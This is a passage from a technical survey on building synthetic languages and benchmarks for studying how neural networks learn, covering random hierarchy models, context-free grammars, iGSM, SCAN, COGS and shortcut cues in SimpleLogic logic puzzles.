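To write a problem, the program picks a label and replaces it with one of its *m* strings. It then replaces every symbol in that string with one of the symbol's own *m* strings, and so on for *L* levels. The learner sees only the bottom row, which has *s*^*L* symbols, and must name the label. The program draws the replacement rules at random once per language, ensuring that no string can come from two different symbols. The *m* strings for one hidden symbol are *synonyms*, because swapping them never changes the label.

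Suppose there are 8 labels, 8 symbols per level and 8 synonyms per symbol, with strings of length 2 and three levels. Each input then has 8 visible symbols, and there are 8^8 possible inputs, about 16.8 million. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need roughly

*P* = *n*c · *m*^*L*

training examples to bring their error below a tenth of what guessing would give. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or one possible input in 4,096. Networks with only two layers needed a fixed share of all possible inputs, which quickly becomes impractical as the inputs get longer.

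The formula comes from comparing signal with noise in counts of how often each string of length *s* occurs with each label at one position in the bottom row. Synonyms have the same true frequencies because the same hidden symbol produces them, while other strings usually differ. For a given label, *m*^*L* sequences of choices lead to that position, spread over *mv* possible strings. The signal is the variation in the strings' shares relative to the average, which is about (*m*^*L*/*mv*)^(−1/2). With *P* examples, a particular string occurs with a particular label about *P*/(*n*c*mv*) times, so the noise, which is the relative error in counting, is about (*P*/(*n*c*mv*))^(−1/2). The signal exceeds the noise when *P* is greater than *n*c*m*^*L*. In the example, both are about 35% at 4,096 examples.

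Cagnetta and colleagues also checked that trained networks treat synonyms as equivalent, by exchanging synonyms in the input and measuring how much the networks' internal activity changed. The activity became insensitive to the exchange at the same training-set size at which the networks learned the task. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) supplies some of the missing theory by proving that deep convolutional networks can learn such languages from inputs and labels alone. The true rules cannot in general be recovered exactly from such data, but each layer can learn a good enough substitute.

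In one experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues chose the rules so that every string, at every level, occurred equally often with every label. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Schwartz and Stanovsky had warned that balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn. Here the target rule was still present, but the networks had lost the partial correlations that would have led them to it. Designers should therefore hesitate before removing every correlation between short strings and answers, since networks can use some of them to learn which strings are synonyms.

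### Next-token training and varying trees

Language models usually have no labels to learn from, only the next token. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, worked out the data requirement for predicting the last symbol of a sequence from the others. To use the hidden structure up to level ℓ, a model needs about

*P*ℓ = *vm*^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − *m*/*v*^(*s*−1))

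sequences. With 32 symbols, 8 synonyms and strings of length 2, this is about 340 sequences for the first level, 22,000 for the second and 1.4 million for the third. Each further level multiplies the requirement by *m*², or 64. The error of the transformers they trained fell in steps, roughly where the formula predicted.

If *m* equals *v*^(*s*−1), every possible string has a meaning, all sequences are equally likely, and a model cannot predict the next token better than chance. A language for next-token training must therefore leave some strings without a meaning. The earlier classification example used every string but was still learnable because its labels provided the signal.

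In both of these versions every string has the same length, so the learner does not have to work out where one string ends and the next begins. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) lets each hidden symbol produce either two or three symbols. The visible string "abc" might then be a single unit, or "ab" might be a unit and "c" the start of the next, so the learner has to find the boundaries as well as the synonyms.

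They designed an algorithm that does this by counting how often pairs and triples of neighbouring symbols occur with each label, then subtracting from the triples whatever the pairs inside them explain. If each symbol has *m*₂ strings of two symbols and *m*₃ strings of three, and *p*₂ is the probability of choosing a two-symbol string, the data requirement grows as

*P* ≈ (*p*₂²/2)^(1−*L*) · *v* · *m*₃ · *m*₂^(*L*−1).

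With 16 symbols, two levels, *p*₂ = ½, *m*₂ = 4 and *m*₃ = 64, this comes to 32,768 examples, up to a constant factor. Doubling the number of symbols while using the same fraction of the possible strings multiplies this number by 16.

Convolutional networks and transformers both followed this scaling. Parley and colleagues proved that their algorithm recovers the rules when the vocabulary is very large. The match in data requirements supports the idea that trained networks work in the same way, but this is still a conjecture. Their grammars also give every branch the same depth, which natural sentences don't have.

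When a large share of the possible strings was in use, some sentences could be derived from more than one label, and the networks' error levelled off at the lowest value any method could reach. A designer who adds surface forms of different lengths should therefore use the solver to check for sentences with more than one reading. Otherwise, errors on sentences whose label cannot be determined will count as failures of the model.

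More wordings helped with the biographies, whereas in the random hierarchy model every extra synonym raises the amount of data needed. This is partly because the variety is arranged differently. A biography has one layer of rewording, and training repeats the same fact in each new form. In the random hierarchy model, rewording happens at every level and the effects multiply, so with three levels, doubling the number of synonyms makes the classification task require eight times as much data.

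### When wording follows topic

A dataset with many sentence patterns can still reveal the answer if each topic has its own pattern. Shaib and colleagues built their dataset of Wikipedia facts to have this flaw. It contains 21,606 examples about 10,225 subjects and 17 types of fact. They kept the wording neutral. For example, a sentence about a country links the subject to it only with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with".

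Larger models did not do better. When a fact appeared in another type's pattern, accuracy fell from 93% to 42% for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and from 94% to 40% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The drop was about as large in versions without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests.

The neutral wording makes these drops harder to interpret. If a sentence states only that two things are associated, its pattern is the only clue to which association is meant. In one test item, the model had to complete a sentence linking the United Kingdom to something, in the pattern for countries. It answered "England", which was marked wrong because the expected answer was "London". A person might well have given the same answer. In this training set, the pattern had arguably become part of the meaning, so some of the drop reflects unclear questions. A cleaner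 test would name the relation in words and vary the pattern independently.

Shaib and colleagues tested released models on instruction data that OLMo-2 had been trained on. When the wording came from another task, GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36% on tweet sentiment, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 100% to 44%. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, OLMo-2 fell from 61% to 46% and GPT-4o from 44% to 21%, while Llama-4-Maverick barely changed, going from 84% to 81%.

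These figures are suggestive at best. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that they could not confirm whether GPT-4o or Llama-4 had trained on this data. They also treated a wording as familiar for an item if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it did not. Any model that finds some wordings harder than others would then score lower on the "unfamiliar" ones, whether or not it had linked wording to topic. The synthetic experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided which pattern went with which type of fact.

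Varying the wording also leaves correlations in the content intact. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's, with 50 different texts for each of 10,000 people. They set a probability ρ that a person's attribute was the one assigned to their surname, and otherwise drew it uniformly from all possible values. As ρ rose, models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters recalled fewer facts about people in their training data. They also became less likely to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, although they had been trained to do so.

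### Choosing the forms

The number of forms needed depends on what varies. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, with two shuffled rewrites per person, a classifier identified the employer 93% of the time at the first point in the biography. With five, accuracy was almost 100%. The rewrites were drawn from about 50 templates per attribute. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) later used 21 to 33 templates per attribute in a dataset of 10,000 people. There seems to be no good evidence for an exact minimum, but a designer can find one for a particular language by training small models with two, five and ten forms.

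It costs little to draw new forms each time a fact appears. A later paper in the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), describes a dataset that chooses new templates and a new sentence order for every biography it writes. With 50 templates for each of six sentences, there are 50^6 × 6! possible biographies of one person, about 11 trillion, so a model that reads about someone 1,000 times will almost never see the same text twice. (Developers who rephrase web pages for natural-language models are after a similar benefit.)

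The writer should choose a form without any information about the content or the answer. A later filter can still link the form to either one. For example, if the program discards long texts, long templates will survive mostly with short names. The designer should therefore count how often each template appears with each topic and answer after all filtering. To measure how much such a link matters, a designer can introduce it deliberately, with an adjustable strength like Wang, Dong and colleagues' ρ, and train a model at each setting.

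Designers must keep some forms out of training, and how they hold them out determines what the test can measure. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) divide the templates into training and test sets separately for each person. A template held out for one person still appears in training for others, so a wrong answer is unlikely to come from unfamiliar wording. The paper also computes the error of an ideal model that predicts only from how common each attribute value is. For 200 equally likely birth cities, that error is log 200, and a model with a lower error must have learned something about particular people.

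Holding out a template for everyone is a harder test, because the model must also cope with an unfamiliar sentence. To detect a link between wording and topic, the designer needs to train on every pattern and every topic but keep some pairings for the test. In all these cases, the held-out forms should differ in structure, not just vocabulary. Shaib and colleagues' smallest model scored 91% when they put synonyms into the pattern it had trained on, but 53% when they restructured the sentence.

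## Controlling the vocabulary and the grammar

A writer draws its words from a list and arranges them by a grammar, however many templates it has. The designer controls how many words there are, how often each one occurs, and which combinations appear in training. A word list with all three fixed is a *controlled vocabulary*. A language with a small vocabulary can be harder than one with a large vocabulary, because each word has to appear in many different roles.

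### A grammar with three visible symbols

Part 1 of *Physics of Language Models* trains transformers on *context-free grammars*, in which each rule replaces one hidden symbol, regardless of the symbols around it, with a short sequence of symbols. The random hierarchy model is a grammar of this type. The hardest of the paper's main grammars, cfg3f, has seven levels, with one starting symbol at the top and three symbols at each level below. Each hidden symbol has three or four rules, each producing two or three symbols at the next level. The symbols at the bottom level are the visible tokens 1, 2 and 3. The median string length is 247 tokens, and the maximum is 729.

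Five of the lowest rules are enough to show why these strings are hard to read:

- 7 → 2 2 1
- 8 → 3 3 1
- 8 → 1 2
- 9 → 3 3
- 9 → 1 1

Start from the hidden symbol 13 and apply 13 → 11 12. The rules 11 → 8 8 and 12 → 7 9 7 then give 8 8 7 9 7, and replacing the first three of these symbols gives

3 3 1 | 1 2 | 2 2 1 | …

The bars are only for the reader, and the model sees none. Now start from 14 and apply 14 → 10 12, 10 → 8 9 9 and 12 → 7 9 7. The result is 8 9 9 7 9 7, and the part after the 8 can begin

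3 3 | 1 1 | 2 2 1 | …

Both strings contain 3 3 1 1 2 2. After these six tokens, the first 1 could either end an 8 or begin a 9. The next token resolves the ambiguity, since it is 2 in the first string and 1 in the second. The same ambiguity occurs one level up, where two 8s in a row may be a complete 11 (11 → 8 8) or the start of a 12 (12 → 8 8 9).

The standard way to resolve this is *dynamic programming*. A program works out which hidden symbols could have produced each short stretch of the string, stores the results in a table, and combines neighbouring stretches into longer ones until it covers the whole string. The work grows with the cube of the string's length. By the paper's estimate, a person with the rules might need scratch paper and half an hour to check one string.

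A model that looks only at nearby tokens will therefore tend to break the rules of such a language. Memorising strings will not help either, because cfg3f probably has more than 10^80 of them. Transformers the size of GPT-2 small nevertheless learned to write valid strings most of the time after training on about 4.9 billion tokens. Their internal activations also encoded which hidden symbols had produced each stretch of a string, although those symbols never appeared in the training data.

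### Why fewer symbols can be harder

For comparison, *Physics of Language Models* derives a grammar from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated with their grammatical structure. The grammar has 44 symbols, for parts of speech and types of phrase, and 156 rules. A transformer with 135,000 parameters wrote valid sequences about 95% of the time, and one with 1.3 million parameters did so 99% of the time. Models this small could not learn cfg3f. In the English grammar, you can often tell from two neighbouring symbols which phrase they belong to. For example, an adverb followed by an adjective must be part of an adjective phrase. This is harder in cfg3f because it has only three symbols, so most pairs can occur in many places.

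The English sequences are also much shorter, at 28 tokens on average against more than 200, so the number of symbols is not the only difference. Two other grammars in the paper make a fairer comparison. They also have seven levels, but up to 81 symbols at a level, and the models learned them very easily. (One sentence in the paper's appendix states that more symbols make a grammar harder, but the results point the other way.)

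More symbols do not always help. By Cagnetta and Wyart's formula, cutting the 32 symbols of the earlier example to 16 lowers the number of sequences needed for the first level from about 340 to 256, but cutting them to 9 raises it to 648. A large alphabet gives the model more to learn, while a small one leaves fewer impossible pairs of symbols to learn from. The difficulty also depends on the number of rules per symbol, so a designer who wants to know the effect of either number should change one at a time.

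### Names spelled with four tokens

A small alphabet also affects how a model reads names. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* introduces Depo, a task in which the model sees the links of a closed chain in random order and must find the item a given number of steps after another. Names in Depo1 are one or two tokens long and drawn from a vocabulary of 50, while names in Depo2 are five to seven tokens long and drawn from a vocabulary of four. The last token of each name comes from a second set of the same size, which marks where the name ends, so Depo2 uses eight distinct tokens for its names.

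Depo1 has 2,550 possible names and Depo2 has 21,504. In Depo2 every token occurs in thousands of names, so its embedding can hold almost no information about any one name. The model has to combine several neighbouring tokens before it can match a name in the question with the same name in the list.

When names span several tokens, the task also tests whether a model can read them. A standard transformer failed completely at 16 steps on Depo2 but did well with small added layers that mix neighbouring tokens, so its failure was not simply an inability to follow long chains. Designers who use multi-token names should also run the task with one-token names, to separate trouble with reading from trouble with reasoning.

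### How often each word occurs

In natural text, a few words are very common and most are rare. The grammars in Part 1 of *Physics of Language Models* are much more uniform because all the rules for a symbol are equally likely. Rare rules would have required larger networks and longer training, and would have made the trained models harder to interpret. For the same reasons, the English grammar leaves out every rule that occurred fewer than 50 times in the Penn Treebank.

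Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* similarly shows the model each person in its invented biographies exactly 100 times. The paper acknowledges that a power law, in which a few people appear very often and most appear rarely, might be more realistic. But the results could then depend heavily on how the rare people's biographies happened to be written.

One experiment in Part 1 did vary word frequencies. It took a grammar with three visible symbols and replaced each symbol with a word from that symbol's list, much as any noun can fill a noun's place in a sentence. The versions differed in the total number of words (90 or 300), whether the lists overlapped, and whether the words in a list were equally common. With separate lists, a transformer that tracks the relative positions of tokens wrote valid strings at least 98.9% of the time in every version. It also scored 100% with 300 words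 and overlapping lists. Frequency made a clear difference only with 90 words and overlapping lists, where uneven frequencies lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 92%. The embeddings of words from the same list became similar, so the model had recovered the categories.

A large vocabulary adds fairly little difficulty for a model as long as each word has one role, but adding grammatical classes makes a language harder to learn. *Analyzing the Linguistic Priors of Language Models with Synthetic Languages* (Tosolini and Blevins, 2025) tested models on artificial languages that ranged from simple verb systems to ones with far more verb classes than any natural language has. The models did consistently better on the simpler languages, and their behaviour suggested that they were memorising the training data instead of generalising from it.

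### Arithmetic without common sense

Ordinary arithmetic problems test several skills at once. If a candle burns for 12 hours at an inch per hour, a solver has to know that candles get shorter, do the multiplication, and work out which quantities matter. iGSM, a problem generator from Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, is designed to test mainly the last skill.

The generator has four sets of categories, each with four layers and 100 items per layer. One set includes schools, classrooms and backpacks. For each problem, the generator chooses some items and draws a random graph that determines which quantities depend on which. A quantity can depend on up to four others, or on a random number. The generator then writes one plain sentence per quantity and shuffles the sentences.

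In one of the paper's easier examples, the task is to find how many backpacks Central High has. Each dance studio has 17 school daypacks, each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of the two. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23, so 17 + 13 = 30 becomes 7. The number of school daypacks in each film studio is 12 more than the sum of its messenger backpacks and Central High's film studios, so 12 + 13 + 7 = 32 becomes 9. Each film studio therefore has 9 + 13 = 22 backpacks, and Central High's 7 film studios have 7 × 22 = 154, which becomes 16, the answer. The problem also describes another school, Riverview High, whose numbers are irrelevant.

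The numbers are unrealistic for a school, so the model can't guess a plausible answer. Calculating modulo 23 keeps the arithmetic simple enough for even a small model to memorise the full multiplication table, so if the model fails, the likely cause is its handling of the dependencies. Since 23 is prime, zero is the only number that determines a product regardless of the other factor.

Words in iGSM keep some meaning from one problem to the next. No problem includes the fact that a messenger backpack is a backpack, so the model has to learn the categories from many problems, each of which contains only a few items.

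Problems that take 15 operations have at least 7 billion different solution patterns, and those that take 21 have at least 90 trillion, not counting differences in numbers, names, irrelevant quantities or sentence order. GPT-2 small has about 100 million parameters, too few to store them all. Trained from scratch on problems with up to 15 or 21 operations, it solved 99% of new problems of the same kind and could also solve longer ones.

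The answers are still not evenly distributed. In a version with arithmetic modulo 5, always answering 0 was right about 32% of the time, compared with 20% under an even distribution. One reason is that any product with a zero factor is zero. Two random factors give zero 36% of the time modulo 5 but only 8.5% of the time modulo 23, so the larger modulus weakens this shortcut but doesn't remove it.

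### Leaving combinations out of training

A designer can leave some combinations of words out of the training data, then test a model on them to see whether it has learned a rule or only the examples. SCAN, from *Generalization without Systematicity* by Lake and Baroni (2017), was an early and influential test of this type. It has 13 words and 6 actions, and its grammar produces 20,910 commands, such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice". Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, then the usual design for translation, and withheld a different part of the language in each experiment.

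| Withheld from training | Best accuracy on it |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The random test showed almost no sign of the other failures. A network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right, because nearly every part of a test command had already appeared in training.

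In each of the last two experiments, the networks saw one command only by itself, but the experiments differed in whether that command's action also appeared in the outputs for other commands. The action for "turn left" is part of the answer to "walk left" and many other commands, so the networks had seen how it combines with other actions. The action for "jump" occurred only as the answer to "jump". Designers therefore need to check which combinations appear in the outputs as well as in the inputs.

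Lake and Baroni acknowledged that a network might have no evidence that jumping is the same kind of action as walking. When they added 8 combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, and it reached 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks could generalise, but they needed many more examples than someone who had understood the rule.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) criticised SCAN because overly simple models could do well on it without the ability it was supposed to test. It proposed a reversed task in which models turn actions back into commands. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up by Lake, Baroni and a colleague that withheld new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". This was a fairer test, but the networks still did not learn the rules. Convolutional networks did better, but their remaining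 errors followed no pattern, which suggests that they hadn't fully learned any of the rules either. Changing the training data helped more, as Lake and Baroni later showed with per-episode renaming.

### COGS

SCAN covers very little of English grammar. Kim and Linzen (2020) designed *COGS* to test far more of it. Its sentence types make up 70–80% of the sentences in five collections of English text. The training set has 24,155 examples and leaves out 21 kinds of combination, which fall into two groups.

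The *lexical* cases put a familiar word into a familiar structure where it has not appeared before. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in the training data, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the test uses it as an object. The *structural* cases combine familiar structures in new ways. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training and as subjects in the test. Other structural cases nest clauses up to 2 deep in training and 3 to 12 deep in the test.

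Kim and Linzen's models, two types of recurrent network and a transformer, got 96–99% of ordinary test sentences right but only 16–35% of the withheld combinations. Accuracy on the withheld combinations varied between training runs that differed only in random seed, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points, so a single run would have been an unreliable measure.

Most of the test cases in COGS are lexical, and these test grammar less well than the structural cases do. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that a model can solve the lexical cases by filling fixed templates with new words. A model can therefore get a high overall score on COGS without solving any of the structural cases.

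Part of the failure came from how the model was set up and trained, not from the language. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) report in *ReCOGS* that other researchers had raised a model's accuracy on the withheld combinations from 35% to 81% by encoding relative word positions and changing how long it trained. The model got 95% of the lexical cases right, but still none in the structural categories that the paper lists separately.

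### When the notation causes the failure

Wu and colleagues traced part of the remaining failure to the notation of the formulas. COGS names each variable after a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, so the cat in "A cat smiled" is x_1. The "x" and the underscore never change, so they carry no information. When Wu and colleagues deleted both, a transformer's accuracy rose from 62% to 81% on names that it had seen only in isolation and now had to use as objects. The deletion also balanced the frequencies of some pairs of neighbouring tokens.

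The variable numbering also caused trouble, because deeply nested sentences are long and their formulas need numbers that were missing from the training data or appeared there in other contexts. Any consistent numbering is logically equivalent, but COGS accepts only an exact match with the expected text. A model could therefore parse a sentence correctly and still fail because it could not write an unfamiliar symbol, the same weakness that Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved for copying. Joining training examples into longer ones and rewriting the formulas without changing their meaning enabled even simple models to solve some structural cases.

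Simplifying the notation can also remove part of the problem that models are supposed to solve. An earlier version of COGS removed the variables altogether, and models scored much better on it. But in that version, the formula for "A zebra needs to walk" means that a zebra needs some zebra, possibly a different one, to walk.

In ReCOGS, the revised version of COGS, variable numbers no longer depend on word position. ReCOGS is easier than COGS in some respects and harder in others, and it was still very difficult for the models that Wu and colleagues tested. The scores of zero on COGS therefore exaggerated a real weakness. The designer of a new language can use the solver to check whether two formulas are equivalent, so that an arbitrary choice of symbols does not count as an error.

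### Words that pretraining has already supplied

Withholding a combination works only if the designer controls all of the model's training data, including the pretraining data. Web text probably contains many sentences with "hedgehog" as an object, so leaving such sentences out of the COGS training data does not withhold the combination from a model pretrained on web text. Najoung Kim, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky argued in 2022 that this uncontrolled exposure to words makes pretrained models look better at combining words than they are.

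*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended their experiment by replacing the words in question with ones that had not occurred in pretraining. The accuracy of the pretrained models dropped sharply, while that of models trained from scratch did not. This supports the argument, although part of the drop may occur because a pretrained model has to fit new words into a network already adapted to other words, whereas a model trained from scratch learns all its words together.

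Pretraining probably helps by more than exposing the model to the test words. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that pretraining on text in other languages, or on computer code, also improved results on SCAN and COGS, although both use English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse. Code is an imperfect control because it contains English words, but text in other languages should contain few of the test words. To measure how well a model combines words, a designer should either train it from scratch or use invented words for the withheld items.

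### A clearer result about a stranger language

Each of these controls makes a result easier to interpret but also makes the language less natural. If a model fails on cfg3f, the designer can rule out unfamiliar words, rare rules and missing background knowledge as causes. But no natural language has only three words and 250-token sentences, and the English grammar in the same study was easy for models a small fraction of the size. Ambiguity that requires dynamic programming may be a much smaller part of reading English than of reading cfg3f.

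In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have done little to establish how relevant hierarchical synthetic languages are to real text. They propose a compromise called a *tree-gram*. Like those languages, this model builds sequences from layers of hidden symbols, but it learns the layers from existing text. One setting controls how many tokens of context it uses and another its capacity, so it can generate artificial text that is closer to or further from the original. With up to about eight tokens of context, tree-grams predicted the next token in a collection of simple children's stories about as well as large transformers, but they fell behind with longer contexts.

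Nobody writes the rules of a tree-gram, so although the designer can control how complex the text is, there is no solver to compute the right answer and no list of the features that might reveal it. Tree-grams are better suited to studying how training depends on the statistics of text than to testing whether a model has learned a particular target rule. To test for a target rule, a designer can instead start with a strict language and relax one control at a time, for example by replacing three symbols with 300 words and then making some words rare, so that any change in the results has a known cause.

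## Breaking the link between problem statistics and the answer

A designer can control the names, wording and vocabulary and still leave a shortcut in the underlying problems. SimpleLogic, the family of logic puzzles about Alice, has fixed wording and adjectives that carry no meaning, yet Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on it relied on statistics such as the number of rules.

### Two samplers for the same problems

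A SimpleLogic problem has up to four rules per adjective, and each rule has one to three conditions. The problem's depth ranges from 0 to 6. For a provable query, depth is the number of steps in the shortest proof.

BERT is large enough to solve all of these problems. Zhang and colleagues worked out a set of parameters for it by hand. With these parameters, the first layer reads the sentences, and each later layer applies the rules once more to whatever the model has proved so far. This 12-layer version solved every problem up to depth 10. They wanted to know whether training would lead to parameters that work as well.

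Drawing evenly from all possible problems would have produced a poor training set. There are so many more ways to write a long problem than a short one that over 99.99% of the draws would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two samplers, each of which can produce every problem in the family:

- The *rule-first* sampler chooses how many adjectives, facts and rules to use, fills them in at random, picks a query and runs the solver to get the answer.
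- The *answer-first* sampler sorts the adjectives into layers and marks each one true or false at random. It then writes rules that lead from one layer to the next and agree with the marks. Finally, it adds random rules, discarding any that would prove a false adjective. The true adjectives in the first layer become the facts.

They drew 560,000 problems from each sampler, 80,000 at each depth, and trained BERT on most of them.

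| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Answer-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answer-first | Answer-first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answer-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Variant of answer-first | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

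At depth 6, the accuracy of the model trained on rule-first problems fell from 95.5% to 57.3% when it was tested on answer-first problems. The same logic applies to both sets, so a model that had learned it would have kept its accuracy. A model trained on both samplers scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new problems from them, but 55.2% on a variant of the answer-first sampler that tends to give queries more alternative proofs.

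Oddly, accuracy in the fourth row of the table rises again at greater depths. *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) reports figures that may explain this. In the rule-first test data, about 80% of the queries at depth 0 are provable, but only 24% at depth 6. Always answering "not provable" would therefore score about 76% at depth 6, so the model's 69.2% accuracy is not evidence that it could reason at that depth.

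### Why more rules make a query likelier to be provable

Adding a rule can complete a proof but never invalidates one. So if the adjectives, facts and query are fixed and a sampler adds random rules without regard to the answer, the probability that the query is provable cannot fall as the number of rules grows.

The answer-first sampler does not meet this condition, because it discards some rules. Zhang and colleagues found that provability still rose with the number of rules, though the curve had a different shape from the other sampler's. A model that has learned from one sampler's problems how many rules make "provable" a good guess will therefore guess less well on the other's.

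In the rule-first data, 49.9% of queries are provable when a problem has 38 rules, and 92.7% when it has 80. More facts also make a query more likely to be provable, since a fact is in effect a rule without conditions. Longer rules have the opposite effect, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one. Zhang and colleagues combine the number of facts and rule length in the *branching factor*, the average length of the rules when each fact counts as a rule of length one.

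### Balancing the number of rules

Zhang and colleagues removed the rule count as a cue by discarding problems from a larger sample, subject to three conditions. First, for every number of rules *x*, half of the queries must be provable:

P(provable | *x* rules) = 0.5.

Second, each number of rules must stay as common as it was before. Third, the dataset must keep its size.

Without the second condition, the model would see very few problems with many rules. The original data had 6,860 problems with 38 rules and 2,322 with 80. Discarding just enough to balance the answers would leave 6,822 problems with 38 rules and 339 with 80.

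These conditions determine how many extra problems the sampler must produce. If a share *p* of the problems with *x* rules are provable, the scarcer answer makes up the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, and a balanced set can use at most twice that share. Keeping the original number of problems therefore requires a sample

*k* = 1 / (2 · min(*p*, 1 − *p*))

times as large. For 80 rules, where *p* is 0.927, *k* is about 6.8. The most lopsided rule count sets the cost for the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues estimated that balancing every count up to 110 rules would take more than 100 times the original data, or 56 million problems and 200 hours on a 40-core computer. They balanced only the counts up to 80, which cover 90% of the data, and this took ten times the original data.

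BERT trained on the balanced problems scored 68.1% on answer-first problems at depth 6, up from 57.3%. At depth 5 its accuracy rose from 75.0% to 81.3%. It also did slightly better on the original rule-first problems, scoring 97.0% at depth 6, up from 95.5%.

The model trained on the unbalanced data scored only 88.3% on the balanced problems at depth 6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it must have been using the number of rules. It probably was, but balancing also increases the share of unprovable problems with many rules, and these may be harder for other reasons. The gain on the other sampler's problems is better evidence that relying on this cue had hurt performance.

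When Enström and colleagues repeated the experiment, balancing again raised accuracy on answer-first problems at depth 6, from 50.0% to 57.2%. But their balanced model only reached the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' unbalanced model, although they used the same settings and random seeds. They attribute the differences to hardware and similar factors. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable, but one run per dataset is too few to measure its size.

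### The cost of balancing several cues

Even in the original experiment, the balanced model got almost a third of the depth-6 answer-first problems wrong. The rule count was only one cue, and cues predict the answer better in combination. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much data was needed to balance a few groups of rule-first problems.

| Problems with | Provable | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
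| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65–2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| 15 facts, that branching factor and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These figures are minimums, because each row covers a single combination of values and other combinations may be more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing many cues together is computationally infeasible. Their calculation assumes that the designer waits for rare problems to turn up by chance and discards the rest, but a designer who knows the rules of the language can build the rare problems directly.

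### Minimal pairs

Consider a problem in which Alice is kind and the query is whether she is quick. The rules are:

- If kind, tall.
- If tall, quick.
- If calm, sad.
- If sad, shy.

The query is provable, because kind leads to tall and tall leads to quick. Swapping the conclusions of the first and third rules changes them to "If kind, sad" and "If calm, tall". Kind now leads to sad and then to shy, so the query is no longer provable. The two problems form a minimal pair. Both have one fact and four rules, and both yield two new adjectives after two rounds of rule application. Each adjective also appears as a condition equally often in the two problems, and the same is true for conclusions.

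A predictor that uses only features shared by both members of every such pair scores exactly 50%. It receives the same information about both problems, so it gives the same answer to both, and one is wrong because the correct answers are opposite. If it outputs "provable" at random with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* on one problem and 1 − *q* on the other, which averages to one half. This is true however the predictor combines the shared features, so pairing balances all of them jointly and requires one extra problem per original.

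Pairs that match only approximately give a weaker guarantee. If a share *d* of the pairs differ in some feature the predictor uses, the predictor might get both members of those pairs right, so its accuracy is at most ½ + *d*/2. With 10% of pairs differing, the limit is 55%. A designer can compute *d* for any feature they list.

Vompa and Tammet used approximate pairs in their 2026 reply to the SimpleLogic results. To make a provable rule-first problem unprovable, their program removes rules or facts one at a time until no proof of the query remains. It chooses removals that keep the remaining problem deep, and it usually adds a replacement for what it removes. A replacement rule has the same conclusion as the original but conditions that don't restore the proof. To make an unprovable problem provable, the program adds a rule that concludes the query and completes a proof, then removes another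 rule with the same conclusion.

The table gives the correlation of several features with provability in the rule-first data, before and after the program added the edited copies.

| Feature | Original problems | Edited copies | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Number of times the query's adjective occurs | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Number of rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |
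| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 |

The pairs almost eliminated the correlation between the number of rules and the answer, but hardly changed the correlation for the ratio of rules to facts. The low overall correlations also come from combining originals and edited copies, which have opposite correlations. A model that could tell the two apart could still use the rule count to predict the answer, by interpreting it one way for originals and the opposite way for copies. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge this possibility.

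They also balanced depth, which would have prevented the skew in Enström and colleagues' figures. Their training set has 50,000 original problems for every combination of depth and answer. For unprovable problems, they used the forward measure of depth described earlier.

### How much the pairs helped

Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer transformers on rule-first problems and tested them on answer-first problems. They ran 16 combinations of training choices, so they could compare models with and without minimal pairs under different conditions. The most important other choice was *proof training*, in which the model learns from each problem both to answer immediately and to write out a proof, without access to one output while producing the other.

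With proof training, the pairs raised the accuracy of immediate answers by 7.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3.0 across configurations. On problems of depth 7 to 12, deeper than any in training, the gain was 9.2 ± 2.3 points.

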